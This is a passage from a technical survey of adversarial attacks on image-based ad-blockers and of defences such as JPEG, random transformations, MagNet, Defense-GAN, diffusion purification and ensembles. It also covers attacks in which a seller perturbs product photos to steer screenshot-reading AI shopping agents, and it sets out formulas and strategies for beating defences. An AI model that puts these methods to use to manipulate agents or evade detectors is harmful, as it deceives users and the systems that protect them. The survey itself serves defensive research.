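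Rounding has no useful gradient, but it protects less than it seems to. The linear classifier from the first section has 150,528 weights of size 0.001. If rounding reduces its input image to 8 levels per colour, the levels lie about 36 apart on the 256-level scale, so a change of 2 usually disappears. But about one value in 18 is close enough to a rounding threshold for the change to push it across, which makes it jump by 36. On average, the classifier still receives a change of 2 per value, and its total moves by about 1.18. This is why BPDA can treat rounding as if it did nothing. The calculation assumes an even spread of colour values. Pure white is 18 levels from the nearest threshold, so a change of 2 has no effect on a plain white background, and the attacker has to use the more varied parts of the ad.

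JPEG compression is open to the same attack because rounding is its only step without a useful gradient. In 2018, Athalye and colleagues used BPDA against the methods of Guo and colleagues, adding EOT for the randomised ones. They reduced the accuracy of the strongest defence to 0%, using the smallest perturbation budget its developers had considered.

### Average hashing in Ad-Highlighter

Ad-Highlighter already applies a drastic transformation, average hashing, although its purpose is to match slightly different versions of the AdChoices logo. The hash keeps so little of the image that the usual gradient attacks have no useful gradient to follow.

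The transparent rows that Tramèr and colleagues added to the logo defeat average hashing by shifting the pattern. Suppose a logo 16 pixels high shrinks to 8 rows, so that each row of the hash covers 2 pixels. Adding three rows at the top makes the image 19 pixels high, so each row of the hash covers about 2.4 pixels and the top of the logo moves from the first row of the hash to the second. Enough bits change to prevent a match, but the logo looks the same on the page. Average hashing would do very well in a test that allowed only small changes to pixel values, but that result would be misleading.

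Honeypots are even easier to make because the hash ignores how strong the contrast is. A publisher can fade the logo's pattern until it almost blends into the background, and the hash still matches. A visitor sees an empty box, but Ad-Highlighter detects an AdChoices logo. Any transformation that discards information makes more images look alike to the classifier, and some of these may be useful as honeypots.

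### JPEG against an attack on shopping agents

Recent evidence from AI agents that operate a browser by looking at screenshots is more favourable to JPEG. Seip and Hein (2026), in *Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration*, built an attack called PRAC for a dishonest seller who wants such an agent to choose a particular product. The seller can change only the product's own photo, by at most 8/255. PRAC changes the photo so that the model's attention, the weights with which it draws on different parts of the screenshot, concentrates there. The seller doesn't know where on the page the photo will appear or which products will surround it, so the optimisation averages over all five positions in a mock shop and keeps swapping the competing products.

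The table shows how often four agents chose the seller's product. Without an attack, they chose it about 20% of the time. In the last column, the seller optimised the photo through a smooth approximation of JPEG, and Seip and Hein then tested the photo with real JPEG compression at quality 75.

| Agent's model | No defence | JPEG, seller unaware | JPEG, seller adapts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 93.3% | 21.6% | 53.3% |
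| GLM-4.6V | 82.5% | 22.2% | 32.4% |
| Kimi-VL | 97.7% | 19.2% | 34.4% |
| EvoCUA | 75.4% | 27.5% | 45.1% |

JPEG compression removed nearly all of the original attack's effect. Adapting the attack to JPEG recovered 44% of the lost effect on Qwen3-VL and 29% on average across the four models. JPEG is therefore not a reliable defence, but it made this attack considerably harder. A more determined seller might recover more, since Seip and Hein ran this experiment only to show that adaptation helps. The protection also depends on which JPEG quality levels the attacker prepared for. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) found in *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* that robust accuracy with JPEG at quality 20 fell from 70.6% to 58.5% once they added an attack prepared for qualities that low.

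Other transformations had to be fairly strong to work, even against a seller who did not adapt. On Qwen3-VL, random noise with a standard deviation of 2/255 left the attack's success rate at 83.5%, and only noise of 8/255 reduced it to chance. A mild blur left the success rate at 58.1% and a stronger one at 25.1%. The transformations that stopped the attack changed the image far more than the attack did. JPEG at quality 75 altered some pixels by about 100 levels, compared with 8 for the seller's attack. Seip and Hein did not measure how much this harms an agent's normal work, but they expect trouble with small text, which would matter to an ad-blocker that looks for the word "Sponsored" or a tiny AdChoices logo.

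### A barrage of random changes

An attacker can prepare for one fixed transformation, so some researchers turned to large random combinations, because a perturbation that survives one combination should fail on the next. The best-known defence of this kind, introduced in *Barrage of Random Transforms for Adversarially Robust Defense* (Raff, Sylvester and colleagues, 2019), applies several randomly chosen transformations to each image, in random order and at random strengths. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) lists ten groups of these transformations, including swirling, zooming, noise, colour changes and JPEG.

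Raff and colleagues reported up to 24 times the accuracy of earlier work, and they tested an adaptive attack that combined BPDA with EOT. According to an NVIDIA summary, the barrage kept 57.1% "top-5" accuracy under attack. This measure counts an answer as correct if the right category is among the network's five best guesses, so it has no equivalent for an ad-blocker that only decides between "ad" and "not ad".

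The original adaptive attack proved weak. Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022), in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, rebuilt the barrage and tested it on photographs from ten ImageNet categories, with a perturbation budget of 16/255. The original attack had used small neural networks to imitate each transformation and supply its gradient. Each output pixel in these networks could depend only on input pixels fewer than 11 positions away, so the networks could not imitate a crop, which moves pixels much further. This attack left the barrage with 52.32% robust accuracy. An attack that treated each transformation as if it did nothing left 36.49%. The best attack used exact gradients for the 21 of 26 transformations that have them, and left 25.24%.

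Sitawarin and colleagues then tried to build the strongest random defence they could, by searching automatically for the best settings. It had 89.04% clean accuracy and kept 70.79% against standard EOT. A better attack reduced that to 6.34%. The problem with standard EOT was that its gradient varied too much from one set of random draws to the next, so the search made little progress. The new attack made the gradient steadier, partly by changing the loss. For an ad-blocker with two classes, the new loss would be

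L = F_ad − F_other, where F = (1/n) · [f(t₁(x + δ)) + … + f(tₙ(x + δ))].

Here t₁ to tₙ are random draws of the transformation, and f gives the network's scores before it converts them into probabilities. The attack also gave more weight to gradients that pass through the network's shortcut connections, and it used momentum. With momentum, each step partly continues in the direction of earlier steps, so random errors cancel over time. Without it, accuracy fell only to 51%. The full attack needed more than a thousand steps before it stopped improving, but an ad network that prepares its images in advance has time to run them.

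AutoAttack, the standard set of attacks, left the same defence with 85.46% accuracy and so missed almost all of its weakness. It usually stops attacking an image as soon as the classifier gets it wrong once, but with a random defence the classifier may get the same image right on the next draw.

### DRIFT

A newer defence tries to make random transformations hard to average over. Guesmi and Shafique (2025), in *DRIFT*, place four small trained filters in front of an existing classifier and pick one at random for each image. The classifier itself needs no retraining, and the filters take 0.4 milliseconds on the researchers' hardware. DRIFT trains them to keep the classifier's answers correct while making their gradients point in different directions. For filters i and j with gradients gᵢ and gⱼ, it measures agreement as the squared cosine of the angle between them:

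Γ = (gᵢ · gⱼ)² / (‖gᵢ‖² ‖gⱼ‖²).

If Γ is 0, the gradients are perpendicular, and a small step that fools the classifier behind one filter has almost no effect behind the other.

DRIFT's reported results are far better than those of older transformations. On ImageNet with a perturbation budget of 4/255, DRIFT kept 60.19% robust accuracy with a ResNet classifier against PGD combined with BPDA and EOT. JPEG fell to 0% on all four classifiers tested, and the barrage to about 11% or less. DRIFT also preserved more accuracy on clean images. The ResNet classified 84.66% of them correctly with DRIFT, but only 44.97% with JPEG at quality 50.

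The 60% figure is too high, even by Guesmi and Shafique's own measurements. DRIFT's filters have exact gradients, so BPDA only replaces them with an approximation. Accuracy was 53.78% when the attack used EOT alone. These attacks also averaged only five random draws per step. In a separate test with a different classifier, accuracy fell from 57.62% with five draws to 44.39% with ten and 38.57% with twenty. If all four filters are equally likely, five draws miss at least one of them about 77% of the time. An attacker could instead run each filter once per step, which would give the exact average with less computation than five draws.

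Guesmi and Shafique prove, under some assumptions, that a perturbation made for one filter transfers poorly to the others, but their proof doesn't cover an attacker who targets all four filters at once. Suppose the filters' gradients are perpendicular and equally long, and the attacker takes a small step along their sum. The step lowers the loss for every filter, each by half as much as a step of the same length aimed at that filter alone. The attacker would then need roughly double the perturbation budget, which would make the attack considerably harder but not impossible.

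Guesmi and Shafique argue that DRIFT doesn't mask gradients, and show that its gradients have a normal size and match the slope of the loss. Those checks do not rule out the problem that Sitawarin and colleagues found, in which each gradient is accurate but the gradients from different random draws disagree so much that a short attack fails. DRIFT trains for this kind of disagreement, and its main tests used 40 steps. The attack that reduced the tuned random defence from 70.79% to 6.34% would therefore be an obvious next test.

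### Random changes on a real web page

Attackers of page-based ad-blockers already have to handle a lot of variation. The full-page mask of Tramèr and colleagues worked on new sites and survived scrolling and resizing. It also survived a severe fixed transformation, because the detector shrinks each screenshot to 416 by 416 pixels, about a twelfth of the original pixel count. The attackers already summed their loss over many screenshots, and to prepare for random crops or shifts they would only have to include these in that loss.

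Extra randomness of this kind may therefore require little more from a publisher than extra computing time. The argument is weaker for JPEG, strong blur and colour changes, because scrolling does not have similar effects. It is also weaker for an ad network that controls only its own ads, much like the seller in PRAC. Tramèr and colleagues consider random predictions ineffective for ad-blockers, but they rely mainly on studies of general image classifiers.

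An attack on an ad-blocker doesn't need to succeed every time. An ad that gets through on half of all page views still earns money on those views. Repetition helps publishers even more when they use honeypots. Suppose a random defence lowers the chance that the ad-blocker removes a given honeypot to 30%. If the publisher puts ten on the page and the ad-blocker makes fresh random choices for each, the chance that it removes at least one is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. The ad-blocker could make its decisions more consistent by averaging many random draws for each image, but every extra draw requires another run of the network.

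## Rebuilding the image with a generative model

Compression and blur apply the same rule to every image, but a generative model has learned from many examples what ordinary pictures look like and can use this to rebuild an image. In purification, the classifier sees only the rebuilt version. Most possible combinations of pixel values look like static, and ordinary pictures make up a tiny part of the whole. Researchers call this part the data manifold, and they suspect that adversarial examples lie slightly off it. If so, moving an image to the nearest point on the manifold should remove the perturbation and keep the ad.

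Like most input transformations, purification lets an ad-blocker keep its classifier unchanged. Many purifiers learn only from ordinary images, so the developer doesn't have to guess which attack a publisher will use. Purification is also one of the few defences that researchers have tested on ad classifiers.

### MagNet

An autoencoder uses one network, the encoder, to turn an image into a simpler internal description, and a second, the decoder, to turn that description back into an image. Training adjusts both networks to make the output AE(x) as close as possible to the input x, usually by lowering the average of ‖x − AE(x)‖² over many ordinary images. Because the autoencoder is trained only on ordinary images, it should tend to leave adversarial perturbations out of its output.

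*MagNet* (Meng and Chen, 2017) uses autoencoders to detect adversarial images and to rebuild the images that pass detection. One kind of detector rejects an image x if its reconstruction error ‖x − AE(x)‖, where AE(x) is the autoencoder's output, is above a threshold set to reject very few ordinary images. A second kind rejects x if the classifier's confidence on x differs too much from its confidence on AE(x). If x passes, a reformer gives the classifier AE(x) instead of x. The detectors are meant to catch large perturbations, and the reformer to remove those too small to detect.

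MagNet did well against attackers who knew the classifier but not the defence. On CIFAR-10, it rejected or correctly classified 76 to 100% of adversarial examples, depending on the attack. Accuracy on clean images fell from 90.6% to 86.8%. But when Meng and Chen ran an attack through the reformer, every adversarial example succeeded. They argued that no defence could be expected to withstand an attacker who knows its weights, so they proposed keeping the attacker uncertain about the weights by training eight autoencoders and picking one at random for each image. When an attack targeted one of the eight, accuracy was about 81%.

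The random choice alone would produce almost exactly that figure. The defence picks the attacked autoencoder one time in eight, and accuracy is then about 0%. The other seven times it is about 92.5%, and 7/8 × 92.5% ≈ 81%. The attack did not transfer to the other autoencoders, but it targeted only one.

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, aimed at many. They assumed that the attacker knows how MagNet works but has none of its weights, so they trained 32 autoencoders of their own and looked for a perturbed image x′ that minimises

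‖x′ − x‖² + c · ℓ_c(x′) + d · ℓ_d(x′).

The first term keeps the perturbation small. The term ℓ_c adds up, over all 32 reformers, how far the classifier is from giving the wrong answer the attacker wants, and ℓ_d adds up how far each detector's reading exceeds its threshold. The numbers c and d set the balance between the terms. Carlini and Wagner then tested the resulting images on a separately trained MagNet, and the attack succeeded on 99% of handwritten digits and 100% of CIFAR-10 images. On CIFAR-10, the average perturbation size (ℓ2 norm) rose from 0.30 without a defence to 0.45 with MagNet, so the defence made the attack slightly harder. Attacking an ad-blocker would be easier, because the extension would include MagNet's weights.

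They also broke a similar defence, APE-GAN, which failed because its rebuilding network made the perturbation larger. Their adversarial examples were on average 4.3 units away from the original images before rebuilding and 5.8 units away afterwards. A purifier is a neural network too, so an attacker can look for inputs on which it increases the perturbation instead of removing it.

MagNet has weaknesses even against attackers who are unaware of it. According to *On The Utility of Conditional Generation Based Mutual Information* (2018), it is less effective against attacks that limit the sum of the absolute pixel changes than against attacks that limit their Euclidean length.

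### Defense-GAN

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator G turns a short list of random numbers z, called the latent code, into an image, and the discriminator learns to tell generated images from real ones. Training continues until the generator's images resemble the real ones.

Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018), in *Defense-GAN*, used a trained generator to replace the input altogether. Their defence searches for the latent code whose image is closest to the input x, and then classifies that image:

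z* = argmin_z ‖G(z) − x‖², and the answer is f(G(z*)).

No formula gives z* directly, so the defence starts from R random codes, improves each by L steps of gradient descent, and keeps the best result. Samangouei and colleagues used 10 starts and 200 steps in their main tests. The reconstruction is a poor likeness after too few steps and begins to reproduce the perturbation after too many. On handwritten digits under a transfer attack, accuracy peaked at about 93% with 400 steps and fell to about 91% with 1,600.

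Under white-box attacks on handwritten digits, four classifiers kept between 91.6% and 98.9% accuracy with Defense-GAN, compared with at most 33.1% without a defence. Samangouei and colleagues attributed this to the search, because an attacker who wants an exact gradient has to trace the effect of each pixel through all 200 steps, which becomes harder as the number of steps grows.

Athalye and colleagues recognised this as gradient masking. The developers' strongest attack had fooled the most vulnerable classifier only 30% of the time even with no limit on the size of the perturbation, when a working attack should reach 100%. Athalye and colleagues then found adversarial examples among the generator's own images, using perturbations only 1.46 times as large as those that fooled an undefended classifier. A perfect search would return such an image unchanged, and the classifier would misclassify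 it.

The actual search is imperfect, which protected the defence. It usually finds an image slightly different from the adversarial one, and the difference is often enough to undo the attack. Athalye and colleagues therefore had to fall back on BPDA, which treats the search as if it left the image unchanged, and Defense-GAN still had 55% accuracy under this attack. BPDA worked better against PixelDefend, a related defence that rebuilds images with a model that predicts pixel values. The PixelDefend paper reported 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and BPDA cut that to 9%.

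Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues (2017), in *The Robust Manifold Defense*, finished the job in a 2019 revision. Their attack also searches among the generator's images, but it looks for one that still fools the classifier after small random changes:

minimise over z: E_τ[L(f(G(z) + σ·τ/‖τ‖))], subject to ‖G(z) − x‖/784 ≤ 0.0051.

L is low when the classifier is wrong, τ is random noise, σ sets its strength, and 784 is the number of pixels in a digit. The noise represents the imprecision of Defense-GAN's search, and the attack uses EOT by averaging over 100 draws of the noise. The gradient passes through the generator only once, so the number of steps the defence takes makes no difference. Defense-GAN's accuracy fell to 3% with the same perturbation budget that had left it at 55%. With the developers' original settings, its accuracy was 5%.

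Later defences replaced the slow search with an autoencoder. *MAD-VAE* (2020) tested several of these on handwritten digits with an attack of the same kind, and none kept more than 44% accuracy.

### A direct test on ad classifiers

In the Korean-language paper *Perceptual Ad-Blocker Design For Adversarial Attack*, Kim, Kim and Hur (2020) put MagNet and Defense-GAN in front of ResNet and Percival, two of the classifiers that Tramèr and colleagues had attacked. They used Percival as its developers had trained it, and trained their own ResNet on 21,945 images, including 8,348 ads. They trained the autoencoder and the GAN on the same images. For testing, they used the iframes collected by Tramèr and colleagues that were large enough for Percival. This left 40 images, 33 of them ads.

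They attacked all 40 images. A successful attack either hid an ad or made a harmless image look like one. Besides PGD, they used two other standard attacks. DeepFool repeatedly treats the classifier as linear and steps towards the nearest point where the predicted class changes. The Carlini-Wagner attack searches for the smallest perturbation that fools the classifier. They describe all the perturbations as hard to see. The table gives the share of the 40 images that each system classified correctly. In the first four rows, the attacker doesn't know about the defence.

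| Attack | ResNet alone | with MagNet | with Defense-GAN | Percival alone | with MagNet | with Defense-GAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 80% | 80% | 95% | 92.5% | 92.5% |
| PGD | 12.5% | 80% | 60% | 0% | 97.5% | 62.5% |
| DeepFool | 0% | 77.5% | 60% | 0% | 92.5% | 60% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 7.5% | 80% | 70% | 5% | 82.5% | 72.5% |
| Adaptive | n/a | 0% | 62.5% | n/a | 2% (20% by its own counts) | 72.5% |

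MagNet undid almost all the damage from attackers who did not know about it. When it defended Percival against PGD, accuracy was higher than on clean images. This is possible because Kim and colleagues' version reversed the classifier's answer whenever a detector flagged an image. Both defences also helped against a transfer attack, in which adversarial examples made on a substitute network cut ResNet's accuracy to 37.5%. MagNet raised it to 77.5% and Defense-GAN to 75%.

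The adaptive attack defeated MagNet, as expected from the earlier work. The 2% accuracy printed for Percival is probably a misprint for 20%. The same row lists 30 missed ads out of 33 and 2 false alarms on 7 other images, so 8 of the 40 answers were correct. The difference hardly matters to an advertiser, since 30 of the 33 ads got through.

### Did Defense-GAN really hold?

Defense-GAN appears to have survived, and Kim and colleagues recommend it for anyone worried about adaptive attacks. They attribute its success to its complexity. Its developers had given the same explanation before Jalal and colleagues broke it.

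The paper's own table suggests that the adaptive attack was weak. It left ResNet with 62.5% accuracy, while PGD and DeepFool reduced accuracy to 60% without taking the defence into account. On Percival, the adaptive attack did no better than Carlini-Wagner and worse than PGD and DeepFool. DeepFool's results therefore show that both classifiers' accuracy under attack is at most 60%, and choosing the best attack for each image might lower it further.

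Kim and colleagues took their adaptive attacks from earlier papers, including one by Athalye and colleagues, whose attack on the working version of Defense-GAN reduced accuracy only to 55%. They did not try the later attack that reduced it to 3%. That attack would need some adjustment for ads, because it takes its adversarial examples directly from the generator's images, and a generator can copy a handwritten digit far more closely than an ad. The GAN for ads had to represent each picture with 64 numbers, while Percival's network receives 150,528 per picture, so the GAN's copies probably differ visibly from the originals.

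An attacker could get around this by adding only a difference between two generated images to the ad. Suppose the defence maps the clean ad x to the image G(z*), and the attacker finds a nearby code z′ whose image the classifier gets wrong. The attacker then publishes

x + G(z′) − G(z*).

If the generator behaves almost linearly between the two codes, the closest generated image to this new ad is G(z′), so an accurate search would lead the defence to the wrong answer. The perturbation needs to be only as large as the difference between the two generated images, even if both are poor copies of the ad. The attacker would still need to allow for an imprecise search, for example by adding noise as Jalal and colleagues did. Until someone tries this kind of attack on ads, the 62.5% and 72.5% mainly apply to the attack that Kim and colleagues used.

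Even if the scores were accurate, they would not be impressive, because 33 of the 40 images are ads. A program that always answered "ad" would score 82.5%, more than Defense-GAN managed under any attack. Counting missed ads and false alarms separately is more informative. Under the adaptive attack, Percival with Defense-GAN missed 10 of the 33 ads, up from 1 without an attack. ResNet missed 9, up from 4, and raised false alarms on 6 of the 7 other images. An advertising network could therefore get more than a quarter of its ads past either system with an attack that was probably weak.

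With only 40 images, the accuracy estimates are also imprecise. The 95% interval (Wilson's method) is 47% to 76% for 25 correct answers out of 40, and 57% to 84% for 29 out of 40. The seven images without ads are too few to estimate the false-alarm rate precisely. The results also contain small inconsistencies. Percival's clean accuracy without a defence is 95% in one table and 85% in another, and two very different defences produced exactly the same numbers of errors on clean images.

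Defense-GAN would also be hard to use in a browser. MagNet added almost no time, but Defense-GAN added about 2.4 seconds per image, more than 200 times as long as Percival's network takes to classify one. A page with 100 images would need four minutes if the browser handled them one at a time, though Kim and colleagues did not consider the added time per image a serious burden.

They argue that Defense-GAN is even slower to attack. The adaptive attack on 40 images took 1,672 minutes for Percival and 1,849 minutes for ResNet, or about 42 and 46 minutes per image. But an advertising network can prepare its images in advance, and a campaign with 20 images would take about 15 hours on one machine. Athalye and colleagues had warned against counting the attacker's computing time as robustness. Their search among the generator's images took less than a minute per digit.

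### Diffusion purification

Newer purifiers use diffusion models, the kind of model behind many image generators. A diffusion model learns to remove noise. During training, it sees pictures with random noise added and learns to estimate the clean picture underneath. To purify an image x, the defence first adds noise of its own,

x_t = a_t · x + b_t · ε,

where ε is random noise and t is the noise level, between 0 and 1. As t rises, a_t shrinks and b_t grows, so less of the image remains. The diffusion model then removes the noise in one or more steps, and the classifier receives the result.

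The added noise is meant to mask the perturbation. Noise with a standard deviation of 80/255, for instance, is ten times as strong as a perturbation of 8/255. The denoiser then estimates the original content, and tends to produce something that ordinary pictures contain. But the noise also masks fine detail, so the choice of t is a compromise. Broad patches of slightly altered colour are harder to remove than fine speckle, because random noise averages out over a large area and the patch remains.

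Diffusion purifiers add random noise, so each run gives a slightly different image and an attacker has to use EOT. The attacker also has to compute gradients through every denoising step, which takes a lot of memory and time. This resembles the situation with Defense-GAN. Lin and colleagues point out that, on ordinary image classifiers, attacks that account for the defence have lowered the robustness that developers first reported for diffusion purification.

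### Shop pages read by an AI agent

There seems to be no published test of diffusion purification on ad classifiers, but Lin and colleagues tested it on a similar problem in November 2026. They built mock shop pages of 960 by 540 pixels, each with five products, and asked an AI agent to choose a named product from a screenshot. The agent used Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model that accepts images and text. The attacker was a seller who wanted the agent to choose a particular wrong product and could alter only that product's photo.

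The seller could change each pixel by up to 64/255, which is visible, but two people who checked the photos could still recognise the products. Attackers unaware of the defence had eight perturbations for each page. Five were broad, smooth changes. The other three were optimised through random JPEG compression, rescaling, noise and blur so that they would survive ordinary handling on the web. Lin and colleagues counted a page as correct only if the agent withstood whichever perturbation worked best against the defence being tested. Without a defence, the seller's product won on 43 of 60 pages.

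Most of their purifiers worked on overlapping tiles of 256 by 256 pixels, because shrinking the whole page to the diffusion model's input size would blur small details. The main one was a faster version of Divide-and-Conquer, an existing method that adds more noise to the parts of the page that the agent's vision network responds to most strongly (t = 0.4) than to the rest (t = 0.2). A stronger setting raised the noise level for the rest of the page to t = 0.3. They compared these with a purifier that used one fixed noise level everywhere, and with simple transformations that reduced accuracy on clean pages by about as much.

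In the last column of the table, the attacker knows the defence and optimises the photo through it for the exact page used in the test.

| Defence | Accuracy lost on clean pages | Accuracy, attacker unaware | Accuracy, attacker adapts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divide-and-Conquer, four steps | 3.0 points | 87.5% | 57.5% |
| The same with more noise | 5.3 points | 89.2% | 80.8% |
| Fixed noise level of 0.2 | 4.0 points | 85.0% | 50.8% |
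| JPEG, quality 60 | 3.0 points | 40.0% | 8.3% |
| Random noise of 16/255, no denoising | 3.4 points | 39.6% | 12.1% |

Against attackers unaware of the defence, diffusion purification worked more than twice as well as the simple transformations. This result held on new pages and, for the web-resistant perturbations, on a second model. JPEG at quality 10 came closer, at 68.3%, but lowered the score on clean pages by 7.5 points. Under the adaptive attack, the diffusion purifiers lost between 8 and 34 points but still did far better than JPEG or noise alone.

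Attempts to tailor the noise to the attack did not help. SSNI, a purifier that estimates how much noise each input needs, kept 56.7% accuracy against attackers unaware of the defence. A fixed noise level that reduced accuracy on clean pages by the same amount kept 75.0%. SSNI's estimator did not distinguish the smooth perturbations from normal content, so it chose nearly the same level for clean and attacked photos. Removing the extra noise that Divide-and-Conquer adds to the most important regions made no clear difference.

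Lin and colleagues call the figures under adaptive attack upper bounds on robust accuracy, because a better attack could only lower them. There is good reason to expect a better attack, since theirs ran for 60 steps and averaged over only two draws of the noise at each step, whereas the one Sitawarin and colleagues used to break random transformations needed more than a thousand steps. When Lin and colleagues tripled the number of steps on 20 pages and added a restart, the fixed-level purifier lost another 15 points, while Divide-and-Conquer lost only 2.5.

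They also tested on ten pages whether a larger perturbation budget lowered accuracy further. Accuracy with Divide-and-Conquer was 70% at 8/255 and 75% at 24/255, and it fell to 30% only at 128/255. Ten pages are too few to be conclusive, but an attack that gains nothing from three times the budget is probably missing adversarial examples that exist. The 80.8% for the stronger setting may also overstate robustness. More noise may make the agent more robust, but it also makes the gradient less reliable, and this experiment can't separate the two effects.

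### What carries over to ad-blocking

Like the seller in PRAC, this one is in much the same position as an advertising network. The adaptive seller had one advantage, however, because the attack used the exact page on which the agent would see the photo. An advertising network wouldn't know the exact page, which would be a disadvantage against a page-based ad-blocker but not against Percival, which judges each picture separately.

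The perturbation sizes carry over less well, since an advertising network would hardly want to deliver a client's ad with changes of 64/255. Lin and colleagues' main test of faint perturbations (8/255) used photographs containing text and attackers who did not know the defence. Divide-and-Conquer kept 87.6% in that test, compared with 22.8% without a defence. Their only adaptive results at that strength come from the check on ten pages, where the two purifiers kept 70% and 80%.

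Purification can also damage small text, such as a disclosure label. On questions about text in photographs, shrinking the image to 256 by 256 pixels before purifying it reduced accuracy on clean images by 35.7 points. Purifying the image in tiles cut the loss to 4.0 points when the agent took a majority vote over 20 draws, but only to 10.8 points when it averaged the scores of four draws. An ad-blocker could not avoid the problem by purifying everything except the label. In the shop, purifying only the product photos reduced accuracy about as much as purifying the whole page, because the pixels that determine the answer are also the ones that the attacker alters. The diffusion model was trained on photographs, and its effect on the logos and small print of real ads is unknown.

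Lin and colleagues also did not test anything like a honeypot. Heavy noise might erase the very faint patterns that fooled average hashing, but a publisher could optimise a honeypot through the purifier just as an advertising network could optimise an ad.

Speed remains the largest practical obstacle. The original Divide-and-Conquer method takes 200 denoising steps and needed 45.6 seconds per draw for a shop page. The four-step version needed 1.05 seconds and was about as robust against unaware attackers, but the agent used four draws per page. The tests ran on an NVIDIA H100, a data-centre chip. A shop page takes about 15 tiles, and one of Percival's small pictures would fit in one. If time depends only on the number of tiles, four draws for each of 100 pictures would take about 28 seconds on the same chip, and much longer on a laptop. The browser could show the page first and purify the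 pictures in the background, as Percival can do with classification, but users would then see many of the ads for most of that time.

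## Combining several classifiers or picking one at random

An ad-blocker without enough time for purification can still run several small networks. Percival's network takes 11 milliseconds per image, so three of that size would take about 33 milliseconds. Classifiers that make a decision together are called an ensemble, and the hope is that a perturbation made for one of them will fail on the others.

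An ad-blocker with an ensemble of classifiers can run them all and average their scores or count their votes. It can instead pick one at random for each image, which takes no more time than running a single network. It can also combine detectors that work on different principles, such as text recognition, logo matching and a neural network, and block only when a set number of them fire.

### One perturbation for several classifiers

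An attacker who has all M classifiers writes down a loss for each and looks for one perturbation that lowers the sum:

minimise over δ: L₁(x + δ) + L₂(x + δ) + … + L_M(x + δ), subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε,

where ε is the perturbation budget. This is the method for making a universal perturbation, except that the sum runs over classifiers instead of images. Each step takes M times as much computation.

Sometimes the attacker doesn't need the sum, because a perturbation made for one classifier also works on another. Networks that learn the same task from similar pictures tend to rely on similar patterns, so their gradients partly agree. Suppose two linear classifiers, A and B, each have 150,528 weights of size 0.001, like the one in the first section, and their weights have the same sign at 60% of positions. A perturbation of 2/255 made for A moves A's total by 1.18 but B's by only 1.18 × (0.6 − 0.4)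 ≈ 0.24, so it may not transfer. If the attacker changes only the values where the signs agree, both totals move by 1.18 × 0.6 ≈ 0.71. Even if the signs agreed only by chance, at half of the positions, both totals would move by 0.59. Poor transfer between two classifiers does not mean that they are safe together. In this example, doubling the budget to 4/255 would move both totals by 1.42, which is more than the original perturbation moved A's total.

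Adversarial examples made to fool one classifier can often fool others with very different designs. *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (2025) cites an attack that alters text to fool classifiers. It always fooled the convolutional network it targeted, and the same altered texts fooled a recurrent network 84.9% of the time and BERT, a language model, 90.2% of the time.

A small piece of evidence comes from ad-blocking itself. Tramèr and colleagues found that some of their altered AdChoices logos fooled both text recognition and SIFT matching, two methods with little in common, although they had made each logo to fool only one. They don't report how often this happened, and they did not optimise a logo against both methods, but they say their attacks extend easily to several classifiers.

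Mixing detectors also takes time. In tests, text recognition took about 100 milliseconds per image, which added 14 seconds on some websites. Ad-Highlighter leaves it off by default.

### Any detector or all of them

Unlike most users of ensembles, ad-blockers face attackers who benefit from both missed ads and false detections. Suppose an ad-blocker has three detectors that fail independently, and an attack fools each of them 90% of the time, whether it is hiding an ad or building a honeypot. If the ad-blocker blocks whatever any detector flags, an ad has to fool all three, which happens 0.9³ ≈ 73% of the time. A honeypot has to fool only one, so it succeeds 1 − 0.1³ = 99.9% of the time. Blocking only what all three flag reverses the two success rates.

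| Rule for blocking | Ads that evade | Honeypots that work |
|---|---|---|
| Any detector fires | 72.9% | 99.9% |
| At least two fire | 97.2% | 97.2% |
| All three fire | 99.9% | 72.9% |

The majority vote is worse than a single detector on both counts, with attacks fooling it 97.2% of the time instead of 90%. Voting amplifies whichever answer is more common, so it helps only if the attack fools each member less than half the time. *Towards Robust Neural Networks via Random Self-ensemble* (2017) found the same pattern in a network with random noise in its layers. Combining 50 noisy runs raised accuracy by about 8 points under weak attacks but lowered it under strong ones.

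In practice the detectors will not fail independently. If the same images fool all three, every number in the table becomes 90%. Evasion under the "any" rule then rises from 73% to 90%, so the extra detectors add no protection. Honeypots succeed slightly less often, but only because the extra detectors no longer offer extra ways to trigger a block. If the detectors' failures instead overlap as little as possible, evasion is still 70%. Two additional detectors can therefore reduce evasion from 90% to 70% at most, as long as each detector still fails 90% of the time.

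That last condition can also change, because an attacker who has to fool all three detectors with one perturbation must split the budget among them, so each detector may fail less often than it would alone. A publisher building a honeypot against the "any" rule can target just the weakest detector. Even if all three detectors must agree, three independent attempts with a 73% chance of success each would produce at least one working honeypot 98% of the time.

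The better rule depends on where the ad-blocker runs. Honeypots are less of a threat to a browser's built-in ad-blocker than to an extension, so the built-in one can more safely block whenever any detector fires.

### Combining weak defences

He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, tested whether combining several weak defences produces a strong one. They attacked three combinations and measured the ℓ2 size of the perturbation each attack needed.

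Feature squeezing gives the classifier the original image, a copy with fewer colours and a smoothed copy, and rejects the image if the answers differ too much. Reducing the colours is meant to remove small changes to many pixels, and smoothing is meant to remove large changes to a few. On CIFAR-10, He and colleagues got past the combination on every image, with an average perturbation of 0.60. Fooling an undefended classifier took an average of 0.21, and fooling colour reduction alone took 0.95. The combination should be at least as hard to fool as colour reduction alone, so the attack on colour reduction probably missed smaller perturbations that would have worked.

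Another combination consisted of a general classifier for handwritten digits and a set of specialists, each trained on some of the digits. The attack again succeeded on every image, but the average perturbation rose by 81%, from 1.38 to 2.50.

The remaining test is closest to an ad-blocker with an "any" rule. He and colleagues took three published detectors of adversarial examples, which nobody had designed to work together, and rejected an image if any of them fired. To get past all three, they replaced the sum of the detectors' outputs with the maximum,

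D(x) = max(D₁(x), D₂(x), D₃(x)),

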